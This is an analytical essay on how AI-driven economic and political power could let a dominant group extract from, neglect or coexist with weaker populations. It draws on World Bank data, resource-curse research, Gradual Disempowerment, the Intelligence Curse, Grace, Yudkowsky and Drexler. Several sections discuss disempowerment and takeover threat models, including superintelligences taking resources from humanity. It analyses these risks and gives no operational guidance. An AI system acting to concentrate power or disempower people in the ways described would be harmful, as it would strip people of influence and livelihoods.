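The World Bank describes a software developer in São Paulo who writes code with Anthropic's Claude, drafts reports with a tool from the French company Mistral, and runs a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on servers rented from a major cloud provider. She sells to Brazilian farmers, but part of what they pay her goes to foreign companies.

A supplier can charge at most the extra value its product gives the customer over the next best option. Suppose a clinic gains $100 a month from a diagnostic tool and could get $90 of that from a free one. The supplier can then charge up to $10. If the free tool disappears, the limit rises to $100, even though the product is no better. A dominant company can also give access away at first, collect users' data, make it hard for them to leave and start charging later.

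How much suppliers could charge therefore depends on who else can provide AI, and only a few countries can build all the parts. The World Bank's figures show how unevenly these parts are spread:

| Part of the industry | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| All AI models | United States 50.0%, China 24.0%, United Kingdom 5.2% |
| Frontier models | United States 71.3%, United Kingdom 7.0%, China and Canada 4.7% each |
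| Chip design | The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most chips used for training |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan leads; South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips |
| Chip-making machines | ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips |
| Data centres | Mostly in developed countries; China has the second-largest number |

The model shares include models from all years, so they are a better measure of who has built AI over time than of who leads today. A "frontier" model here is one that was among the ten that had used the most computing power when it came out. This definition may understate China's position if its developers get good results with less computing power.

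The World Bank expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output and an amount few governments could match. But no country controls every part of the AI industry, and even the United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

### The argument that extraction has begun

The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI* (2025), argues that the leading AI companies are already a new form of empire. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom* reports the four parallels Hao draws with older empires:

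- They claim resources that are not their own.
- They exploit an extraordinary amount of labour.
- They monopolise the production of knowledge, by hiring most of the world's top AI researchers.
- They describe themselves as good empires in an existential race, with a mission to bring progress to the world.

Hao's evidence on labour includes interviews in Kenya with people who had labelled violent and sexual material for a filter to protect ChatGPT's users. Companies that had spent billions on AI paid some of these workers less than $2 an hour. Tim Gordon, an AI consultant, asked whether such work might still be a path to development, since every industrial revolution has been grim for the people in it. Hao replied that the workers want it to be one, with training, stable pay and health care, but that this almost never happens. A job can be better than a worker's other options even if the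 employer alone set its terms.

The comparison with empires is weaker on political power. Governments still control exports, public contracts and access to their markets, and no AI company taxes Kenyans or runs their courts, although Hao suggests that hardly any government is now more powerful than these companies. Hao also says that the companies are losing money and have no business model that would make them profitable. If so, investors are currently paying for part of what users receive, whereas an empire collects tribute from its subjects. The companies may hope to recover the money once customers depend on them.

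Other critics speak of "digital colonialism" or "AI colonialism". An essay in E-International Relations (2025) argues that rich countries receive the benefits of AI while poorer ones supply cheap labour and minerals and suffer the pollution. It calls for binding labour standards, ethical sourcing of minerals and technology transfer. The word "colonialism" draws attention to this pattern but covers problems with different causes and remedies. A trade union might win higher pay for content moderators, for example, but would not clean up a river polluted by a cobalt mine.

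Chinese state media make the same charge against the West. In the Global Times, the director of an institute at Fudan University warned of "digital colonialism 3.0". The director criticised an American programme to export complete packages of chips, models and software. The US Department of Commerce reported 78 applications for the programme in July 2026. The director argued that countries that rent AI from a few foreign platforms will remain customers and keep supplying data and raw materials while paying "technology rents".

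The article then recommends China's open-source AI and its plans for international governance. It doesn't mention China's control of gallium supplies or its restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in chips. China is trying to sell technology to the same countries, so it gains if they come to distrust American suppliers. The charge can also help local AI companies that want subsidies or protection from foreign competitors, and governments that want better terms. These interests are a reason to check the claims. The World Bank's figures support the claim about concentration, but they don't support blaming only the West for it.

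### Rival suppliers and cheap adaptation

Buyers of AI still have a good deal of choice. Between 2018 and 2024 at least 94 companies developed more than 250 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, and the top place in performance rankings has changed hands several times since early 2025. Competition has also lowered prices, which makes it hard to describe what buyers pay as tribute. Processing a million tokens, or fragments of text, with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later.

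Countries also don't have to build AI from scratch to benefit from it. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said they "do not need large models or big data centers" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. By comparison, the hardware for the most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2025 cost more than $7 billion.

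A defender of the extraction view can accept all this and still point out that the gains are uneven. The World Bank expects that, at current rates of adoption, the productivity benefits of AI will be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. But a widening gap is not in itself extraction, because a country can fall further behind while its people become richer and nobody takes anything from them.

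These objections are stronger against the claim that AI companies are already empires than against the forecast of what a dominant group would do. Buyers have a choice because American and Chinese companies compete and some release open-weight models that anyone can run. A decisive advantage could end that competition. Even now, a country that chooses a different supplier for each part of a system can face technical problems and conflicting foreign rules. Buyers also have much less choice in advanced chips than in models.

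### When dependence becomes coercion

A farmer who buys all their fertiliser from one company depends on that company, but charging for the fertiliser isn't coercion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion means making refusal worse than it would otherwise be. By that standard, a supplier that stops selling AI to a new customer hasn't coerced anyone, because the customer is no worse off than before the sales began.

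The case changes once a country has reorganised itself around the service. If its hospitals have dismissed their record clerks and its tax office has retired its old software, losing the AI would leave the country worse off than if it had never bought the service. The threat to cut off access then works like the employer's guns, and the supplier can use it to demand things unrelated to the service, such as mining rights or a vote at the United Nations.

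The strength of a threat to cut off access depends on how long the country would take to switch suppliers. If losing access cost the country $100 million a month and a replacement took six months to install, the country would give up as much as $600 million to avoid a cut-off. A supplier that earned $10 million a month from the contract would lose only $60 million over the same period. If a replacement could be ready in two weeks, the supplier could extract at most about $50 million. A country can therefore protect itself by keeping a second system ready, even if that system is never used.

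Rich allies are vulnerable too. Google DeepMind is a leading AI laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that its talent now serves American priorities and that American export controls would apply to it in a crisis. Britain might therefore be unable to rely on the laboratory.

A threat can have an effect without being stated. *AI's Political Impact* compares AI with genetically modified crops. Countries with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify an international agreement on the safety of these crops early, while those closer to the United States ratified it later or not at all. Governments may have anticipated what a powerful partner wanted, though they may also have shared its views. Coercion through dependence is therefore hard to detect, because a government that gives in to a threat can appear to agree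 with the country making it.

States that openly cut off supplies of technology or materials have so far mostly done so for reasons other than extraction. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018, and China has restricted exports of rare earths and the technology to process them. Both have used these controls mainly in their rivalry with each other, and there is little evidence yet of a state using access to AI to make a weak country hand over land or income.

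Suppliers have one reason for restraint: customers who are cut off are more likely to find or build a replacement, as the Global Times article points out about American restrictions. A group with a decisive advantage would have less to fear, because it could prevent others from building a replacement. The rice farmer's country might then keep its land, elections and working hospitals, but only for as long as it met the group's demands, which could extend to anything the country had that the group still wanted.

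## The view that the weaker population will be ignored because it is no longer needed

A dominant group can extract only from people who have something it wants. If machines do all the work and the group already has enough land and minerals, it gains nothing by ruling other people or keeping them healthy and educated. People who forecast neglect expect the group to stop buying from the weaker population, paying for its schools and listening to its complaints, even if nobody means any harm. Their forecast depends on a theory of why governments began doing these things.

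### How ordinary people gained leverage

On this account, rulers shared power and wealth because they came to need far more from their subjects. From the late eighteenth century, states replaced mercenaries with mass armies of conscripts. In an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites then had to make ordinary people willing to fight, so they provided public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes public schooling to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. Schools are weaker evidence of the population's leverage than votes, because a ruler may also build them to teach obedience.

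Technology affected how many soldiers a ruler could use. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine (2025), gives an older example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small, dominant elite in chariots could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

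Statistical tests support part of this account. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, including 47 in which a government extended it to poorer men. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during a war. It had no effect on votes for women, whom armies rarely conscripted. Both results fit a bargain in which men received the vote in return for risking their lives. Conscription did not lead to other democratic reforms, as it should have if rulers had been responding to fear of a revolt by armed conscripts.

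Other researchers put more weight on the fear of revolt. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) concludes from worldwide data that the poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the world, unite!* finds that European reforms between 1820 and 1938 fit the threat-of-revolution explanation, with some evidence that war also triggered reform. People who won the vote because the army needed them lose that protection once machines can fight, but the ability to revolt protects people until their rulers can easily suppress revolts.

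Both explanations may overstate rulers' foresight. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examines every democratisation since 1800 and concludes that deliberate concessions explain at most about a third. In most of the other cases, rulers trying to prevent democracy made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. Having rights therefore depends less on being useful than the leverage account suggests. But a ruler with good AI advice and loyal machines might make fewer of these mistakes, or survive more of them.

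### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. A government that lives on income tax gains when a child grows up to be an engineer, so it has a reason to pay for the child's school and for the courts that will protect the engineer's business. If AI can do the engineer's work for less, the government no longer recovers that spending through taxes on the engineer.

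Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, which takes a lot of capital to exploit, has few owners and earns money without much help from the population. Economists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" to be stronger, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need some people to drill, keep order and run the ministries.

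One objection is that some jobs will survive because customers prefer people. For example, most parents would probably rather their children had a human teacher than a machine. Drago and Laine reply that this preference won't keep a school open if the parents have no wages and the state has no financial reason to pay for it.

One suggested way to detect neglect is to watch where states get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A shift towards taxes on AI companies would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove neglect, since Norway treats its people very well despite its oil revenue.

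People can also matter to a government without earning it money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were very poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, find that autocrats in oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that people could still pose such a threat against AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Their forecast of neglect therefore applies best to people who can neither earn money for their rulers nor threaten them.

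### What oil wealth did to governments

Most of the factual support for the comparison comes from research on oil and democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had become a democracy since 1960. It also describes a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say in government. In a field experiment in Indonesia, people monitored their officials more closely after a "taxation" treatment but not after a "windfall" treatment.

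The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which used data going back to 1800, allowed for lasting differences between countries and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the pattern had changed over time. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil countries. The dispute continues, as O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy.

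Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. If this is right, the effect of AI income will depend on who collects it. A government that taxed AI companies lightly would still need its other taxpayers, but the companies would have more money to spend on influencing it.

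Countries whose oil is running out test this in the opposite direction. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries before and after their production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of national output in the first decade, while protests for democracy increased. Following the same countries through the change gives better evidence than simply comparing oil states with other states. The finding isn't reassuring about AI, because AI, unlike oil, may never run out.

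But these studies measure political freedom, and a government can deny people a say while providing well for them. Ross cites research finding that autocracies with more non-tax revenue spent more on social programmes. The oil studies are therefore better evidence that people would lose their influence than that they would lose their income. Oil also mostly helps existing dictatorships last, and the evidence that it destroys democracies is mixed.

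Norway escaped the resource curse because it was already well governed when it discovered oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. It put its oil income into a national fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil Discoveries and Democracy*, find the same pattern more widely. They studied 12 countries whose oil discoveries peaked from the 1970s onwards. For each one they built an artificial comparison country, a weighted average of similar countries without large discoveries. The effect in year *t* is

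effect = Y₁ₜ − Σ wᵢYᵢₜ

where Y₁ₜ is the oil country's democracy score, Yᵢₜ the score of comparison country *i*, and wᵢ its weight. They choose the weights so that the average resembles the oil country before the event. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but countries that had been highly democratic beforehand were unaffected.

The democracies that lead in AI therefore start from a better position than Equatorial Guinea did. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes while the oil money came in, and no democracy has yet had to govern a population whose work it did not need.

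### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues wrote about humanity as a whole losing influence to AI systems, even if none of them rebels. Much of their argument also applies if a small group owns the systems, because it depends on human work losing its value. They argue that people keep institutions useful to them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need people to run them, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. This second protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

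In the economy, the process starts when firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that replace theirs with cheaper AI. People who expect this have less reason to train for threatened jobs, which makes replacement more likely. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Businesses such as coffee shops depend on customers having wages to spend. As wages disappear, firms have less reason to make things for ordinary people and more reason to supply whoever owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford necessities.

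Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas and customs needed people to pass them on. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and spread ideas without human help, and many people may come to rely on them for news, advice and friendship. Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture could then drift away from human interests on its own. A human group that owned the systems would pose a simpler danger, because it could influence what everyone else believed they were entitled to. People could also keep a rich culture of their own but have little influence beyond it, as Kulveit and colleagues say of many Indigenous peoples in North America today.

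Even if elections continued, a government would lose less by taking away its citizens' rights once its revenue came from AI companies instead of workers and machines had replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. AI systems could also draft laws too complex for citizens to follow without more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions can undermine each other as easily as they can correct each other. Voters might tax AI companies when wages fall, but companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and looser rules then let them replace more workers. Redistribution also makes people more dependent on the state. An office clerk who loses her job and lives on a government payment no longer has taxes to withhold from the government, and the government can cut off her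 income.

The effect of this feedback depends on how strongly economic and political influence affect each other. Suppose that automation directly reduces ordinary people's economic influence by 10 points. Each point of economic influence they lose reduces their political influence by *a* points, and each point of political influence they lose reduces their economic influence by another *b* points. The total economic loss is then 10/(1 − *ab*). If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the loss is about 13 points, so the feedback makes little difference. If both are 0.9, it is about 53. If *ab* reaches 1, the loss continues until no influence is left. Nobody has measured these links for AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking related quantities, such as AI's share of national output and the complexity of legislation.

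### What neglect would look like

Suppose the rice farmer's country earns $10 billion a year abroad: $6 billion from clothing, $2 billion from call centres and $2 billion from rice and ore. It spends the money on fuel, fertiliser, medicine and machinery. Automated factories in the leading country then start making shirts for less than the cost of shipping them in, and AI systems take over the call-centre work. The country's foreign earnings fall to $2 billion, although nobody has attacked it or broken a contract. The farmer still has the plot of land and the vote for the local council. But fertiliser is more expensive because the currency has lost value, customers in the city have lost their wages, and the council has hardly any money for the clinic.

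The country's people could still work for each other, since garment workers need rice and farmers need clothes. AI might also make imports cheaper. If their prices fell by four-fifths, $2 billion would buy as much as $10 billion did before. So in the long run, people could lose their export market and still make a living. But the years of adjustment could be deadly in a country that had built its cities around export factories and couldn't make its own medicine.

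The clerk in the leading country might do rather well at first. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects goods and services to become much cheaper and many people to live in comfort for a long time. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he explained why governments had treated people well in the past: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The clerk would now live on a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

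If the total paid out is fixed, the recipients become rivals. Suppose 100 million people share $2 trillion a year, or $20,000 each. If the government stops paying 10 million of them, the others get $22,222. In an ordinary economy, driving out a tenth of the workers would also eliminate what they produce, but here the remaining recipients gain. The government would also have to decide whose way of life deserved support. Duvenaud admits that recipients could instead campaign together for a larger total, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

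Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no job, they could block roads every day, and the government would no longer need to let them move about freely so that they could work. A government that restricted protest would be controlling its people rather than ignoring them, because they could still cause trouble, as in Bales's "Goldilocks zone". The people neglected would be those too weak or too far away to be worth controlling.

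### From neglect to displacement

Neglected people still have land, water and energy that others might want later. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for such resources, and a human group that owned those systems would have the same reason to compete. Duvenaud thinks this competition could begin after a long quiet period, once the machine economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce.

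A long peace would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe. If a dominant group used 1 percent of a region's land and doubled its use every three years, it would need about half the land after 17 years and all of it after 20. The inhabitants might hardly notice for the first ten years, while the group used no more than about a tenth of the land, and then lose half the region in the last three.

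What happened to the weaker population would depend largely on property law. Suppose a farmer's plot earns $500 a year from rice and would earn $50,000 if it were covered in solar panels for a data centre. If courts protect the farmer's title, the farmer can rent out the land and become rich. A tenant on the same plot would have to leave with nothing, and everyone nearby who buys rice would pay more for it. If the courts are weak, someone may seize the land because it is now worth more, or the government may force a sale at its value as a rice field. Evictions and rising prices could thus displace people without military force.

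Property may not protect people forever. Duvenaud imagines a family living on an acre of land until the government, or others in the economy, decide this is a selfish waste of space and energy that could support millions of virtual beings. That part of the argument depends on machines whose welfare seems to matter more than the family's, so it applies poorly to a human group that only wants more power stations.

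Duvenaud's historical example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud says the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which is far from displacement. Duvenaud also concedes that there is no conclusive argument against people keeping a small share of the machine economy's income forever.

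### Securing a share in time

Voters in the leading countries could use the leverage they still have to obtain lasting protection. They could demand a guaranteed income, a public fund like Norway's or personal shares in AI companies. A guaranteed income lasts only as long as each new government keeps paying it. Shares belong to their holders, so a government would have to take them openly, although people short of money might sell them. At a return of 3 percent, $300,000 in shares would pay $9,000 a year.

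Companies can also weaken early promises to share profits as those profits become more likely. OpenAI originally had a corporate structure that would distribute profits above a certain level to the world. By April 2025, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, it was changing that structure to remove limits on how much it could keep.

Voters may also seek protection too late. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified projection in which wages rise during the first stage of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, voters will feel most prosperous while they still have the leverage to demand protection, and many may see no need for it.

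Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Democratic great powers have had less use for mass armies since the late twentieth century, but they have not taken the vote away from men they no longer need as soldiers. Most retired people neither fight nor work, yet governments pay them large pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. These are imperfect tests, since both groups live in countries that still need most of their citizens. Drago and Laine accept that institutions change slowly but think material incentives matter more in the long run. They point out that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, whatever their foraging ancestors had been like.

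Drago and Laine's argument relies heavily on competition. A state that taxes its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that doesn't. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps. But a group with a decisive advantage has no rival to fall behind. It could afford to support everyone, so neglect would be its choice. Drago and Laine still oppose giving anyone that position, because nobody could correct a ruler who turned out to be corrupt.

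Foreigners have much less protection than citizens. A clerk in the country where the AI companies pay tax can vote for a share of their profits, but a rice farmer abroad has no vote there. Norway's oil fund belongs to Norwegians, although people all over the world bought the oil.

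## The view that the two groups will coexist

The rice farmer might keep a plot of land, an income and a local council even without a vote in the country that owns the AI. People who expect this give one of three reasons. The dominant group may gain more from trading with the farmer than from taking the land. It may become so rich that it gives up almost nothing by leaving the farmer in peace. Or its laws and moral rules may stop it from robbing people who can't defend themselves. Each reason can hold without the others. For example, a group that is not generous and has no interest in trading with the farmer may still obey its own courts.

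### Why people don't trade with ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, not because ants are weak. She is responding to people who often cite ants as a reason to doubt that a far stronger party would bother to trade with a weaker one. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, or carry glue to cracks that human hands can't reach. Humans can't get most of this work by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take back a few crumbs.

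Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar. For $5, they could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. People don't make this trade because they can't tell the ants what to do or that they will be paid, and an ant may not remember a deal five minutes later. Even a very simple message, such as an offer of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house, would help both sides.

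Grace wrote about AI systems facing humanity, but the argument applies even better to a human group, because its members can talk to the weaker population, sign contracts with it and pay it in money. Much of what people buy is a service that exists only if somebody agrees to perform it. Grace thinks that people who say "why negotiate when you can steal?" instead picture trade as a swap of objects, which a stronger party could take.

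Being able to talk is not enough, though, because the weaker group also needs something to offer. Ants can do things that humans can't, but Grace accepts that people may at some point have no skill that AI lacks, although they might keep some niche uses for a while. Even people with no useful skill can offer to move out of the way, which saves the other side the trouble of a fight. But they can lose their land through such a trade, like a farmer who accepts a small payment to leave a valley.

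### Trade compared with seizure

Trade can benefit both sides even if one is worse at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo explained why in the nineteenth century with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in one day the stronger side can make 100 machines or grow 100 tonnes of grain, while the weaker side can make 1 machine or grow 4 tonnes. The stronger side gives up one machine for each tonne it grows, while the weaker side gives up only a quarter of a machine.

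Both sides gain if they trade one machine for every 2 tonnes of grain. The weaker side grows 4 tonnes and trades them for 2 machines, twice as many as it could have made itself. The stronger side would have had to make 4 fewer machines to grow that grain itself, so trading leaves it with 2 more machines.

However, Ricardo's principle compares trade only with isolation, and the stronger side could also take the weaker side's land. It might prefer to do so if its better equipment could produce 50 tonnes a day there. The 2 machines it saves by trading are worth 2 tonnes to it, so taking the land gains it more than trade unless conquering and holding the land uses up more than about 48 tonnes a day. The weaker side can't close this gap by accepting fewer machines per tonne. Even if it accepted a quarter of a machine, which would leave it no profit, the stronger side would save only 3 machines.

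Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argues that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay, and many were sent to glue factories. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth at least as much to the Europeans as its owners' labour.

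Yudkowsky adds that a buyer pays a high price only if nobody else sells the same thing for less. If the stronger side could build a robot that grew 4 tonnes a day at a daily cost of half a machine, it would pay at most half a machine for the weaker side's harvest, a quarter of the earlier price. The weaker side could usually switch to another product worth trading. But as robots became cheaper at everything, a day of human work might buy less land and energy than a person needs to survive.

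One answer is that the stronger side could rent the land. At a rent of 10 tonnes a day, the weaker side would receive more than twice what it grew, and the stronger side would keep 40 tonnes without fighting. Seizing the land would then leave the stronger side better off only if doing so used up resources worth less than 10 tonnes a day. A rich group might easily spend less on rent than on a war followed by an occupation.

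But the rent depends on how much it would take to seize the land. If seizure would use up the equivalent of 3 tonnes a day, the stronger side has no selfish reason to offer more than 3 tonnes in rent, and the owners may have to accept less than the 4 tonnes they used to grow, which is closer to extraction than to coexistence. Past trade between unequal peoples also doesn't settle whether the weaker side would keep its land. European colonists bought furs, deerskins and some land from Native Americans for generations, but still took most of the continent.

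### How growth could make generosity cheap

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could create so much new wealth that fighting over shares of it would be foolish. The name, from the economic term "Pareto improvement", refers to outcomes in which almost everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off. In one of Drexler's illustrations, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the global poor remain the poorest but have orbital spacecraft.

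The argument relies on the idea that extra wealth matters less to people the more they have. Drexler represents this with a logarithm, so that each doubling of someone's wealth adds the same amount of benefit. If two sides start with half of everything each, and one of them then tries to take 90 percent of a larger total, the results are as follows:

| Growth in total wealth | Benefit from keeping half | Benefit from taking 90 percent | What the other side has left if it loses |
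|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 30 percent of what it started with |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 7.5 | 200 times what it started with |

Grabbing more than doubles the benefit to the greedy side with 50 percent growth, but adds less than a tenth with thousandfold growth, where even the loser ends up far richer than before. Greed also carries a risk of war. If a failed grab left the greedy side where it began, grabbing would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below 59 percent with 50 percent growth, or below about 8 percent with thousandfold growth.

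A group with a decisive advantage might well meet that condition. With a 2 percent chance of failure, its expected benefit from grabbing would be about 7.3, still more than 6.9. Drexler's argument therefore works best for rivals who can hurt each other, and it gives people who can't hurt the stronger group much less reason to expect protection.

The mathematics also poses a problem, because taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.59 in both rows of the table. This looks small in the second row only because the total gain is larger. In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler acknowledges that the logarithm alone can't show that people will care less about the difference. He relies instead on ordinary psychology, arguing that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a coming windfall of $100 million. His argument also depends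 on leaders making one decision in advance about the whole thousandfold gain. A government that decided year by year would see only a moderate increase each time, and would repeatedly face a choice something like the one in the first row.

A dominant group might already own nearly everything. If it held 99 percent of the world's wealth, taking the rest would make it only about 1 percent richer, so it would give up little by leaving other people alone. Yudkowsky's essay mainly argues against this hope. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he compares a superintelligence giving up that much to Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, giving away $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any particular stranger, but he won't unless he wants to.

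Yudkowsky was writing about machines with no concern for people, so the conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a human group, in which some members will probably care. The richer the group is, the less its members need to care about others to be willing to provide for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and by Yudkowsky's figures 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, would be enough for all humanity. But we can't easily predict who would give even that much. As Yudkowsky observes, people who seem content with very little have never been offered the universe, so their modesty is weak evidence of what they would do with real power.

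### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Jens Jørund Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, disputes the premise of abundance, arguing in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. Tyssedal's earlier *What is a positional good?* (2025) explains how some things can stay scarce however much a society produces. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976, and Tyssedal takes it to mean scarce goods whose supply cannot grow, or can hardly grow without losing quality.

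Nature or history limits the supply of some of these goods, such as beautiful landscapes and paintings by the old masters. Others have social limits. A status symbol loses its value once everybody owns one, a beach is no longer undiscovered once tourists arrive, and only a few people can hold the leading jobs. These goods go to whoever ranks highest in wealth or qualifications. If there are three houses on a lake and everyone's income doubles, the same three buyers will probably get them at a higher price.

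Land is the most important of these goods for the farmer. Suppose that supporting the farmer's country costs the dominant group 5 percent of its output, half for food, medicine and machines, and half in the value of land that the group would like to use itself. If output grew a thousandfold, the same supplies would cost about 0.0025 percent of it. But the value of the land might grow as fast as output, so letting the farmer's country keep it could still cost 2.5 percent.

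Growth can loosen even this limit a little. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats land as one of the basic inputs an economy cannot reproduce, but adds that high land prices have led people to use less of it, for example by building skyscrapers, and may eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth. How much this would help the farmer depends on whether the group expands in these ways before it wants the valley.

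Scarcity can also give a weaker population something to sell. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI makes most goods cheap, people will spend more on status and human connection. They already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them. Human work would survive in such markets because it was scarce, even if inefficient. The farmer might sell hand-grown rice or rooms with a view of an unspoilt valley. But Hirsch's account also suggests a limit, since hand-grown rice would lose some of its appeal if a billion people offered it, and too many visitors would spoil the valley.

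Drexler concedes that status creates a further problem. A poor person can become much richer while a billionaire stays a thousand times richer, so growth can satisfy people who care about relative wealth. It does less for people who want power over others, because that requires somebody else to be subordinate. Such people would have a reason to keep the weaker population alive, but also to deny it self-rule.

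### What rich countries give now

Foreign aid is a rough test of how much rich populations give when nobody can force them. In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their national income, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026). In 2024 they gave $215.1 billion, or 0.34 percent. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 percent, the largest yearly drop on record, and returned to its 2015 level.

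The OECD's figures imply that the donors' combined income in dollars rose by about 6 percent while their aid fell. This is evidence against the idea that generosity grows automatically with wealth. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *International development aid fell by a quarter in 2025* (2026) reports that three quarters of the decline came from the United States.

Donors' core contributions to the United Nations system fell by 27 percent, mainly because the United States cut its own by 87.2 percent, according to the European Commission's *OECD Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). But core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4 percent and for regional development banks by 11.9 percent. Donors' votes in these banks depend partly on what they have paid in, which may be one reason they kept paying.

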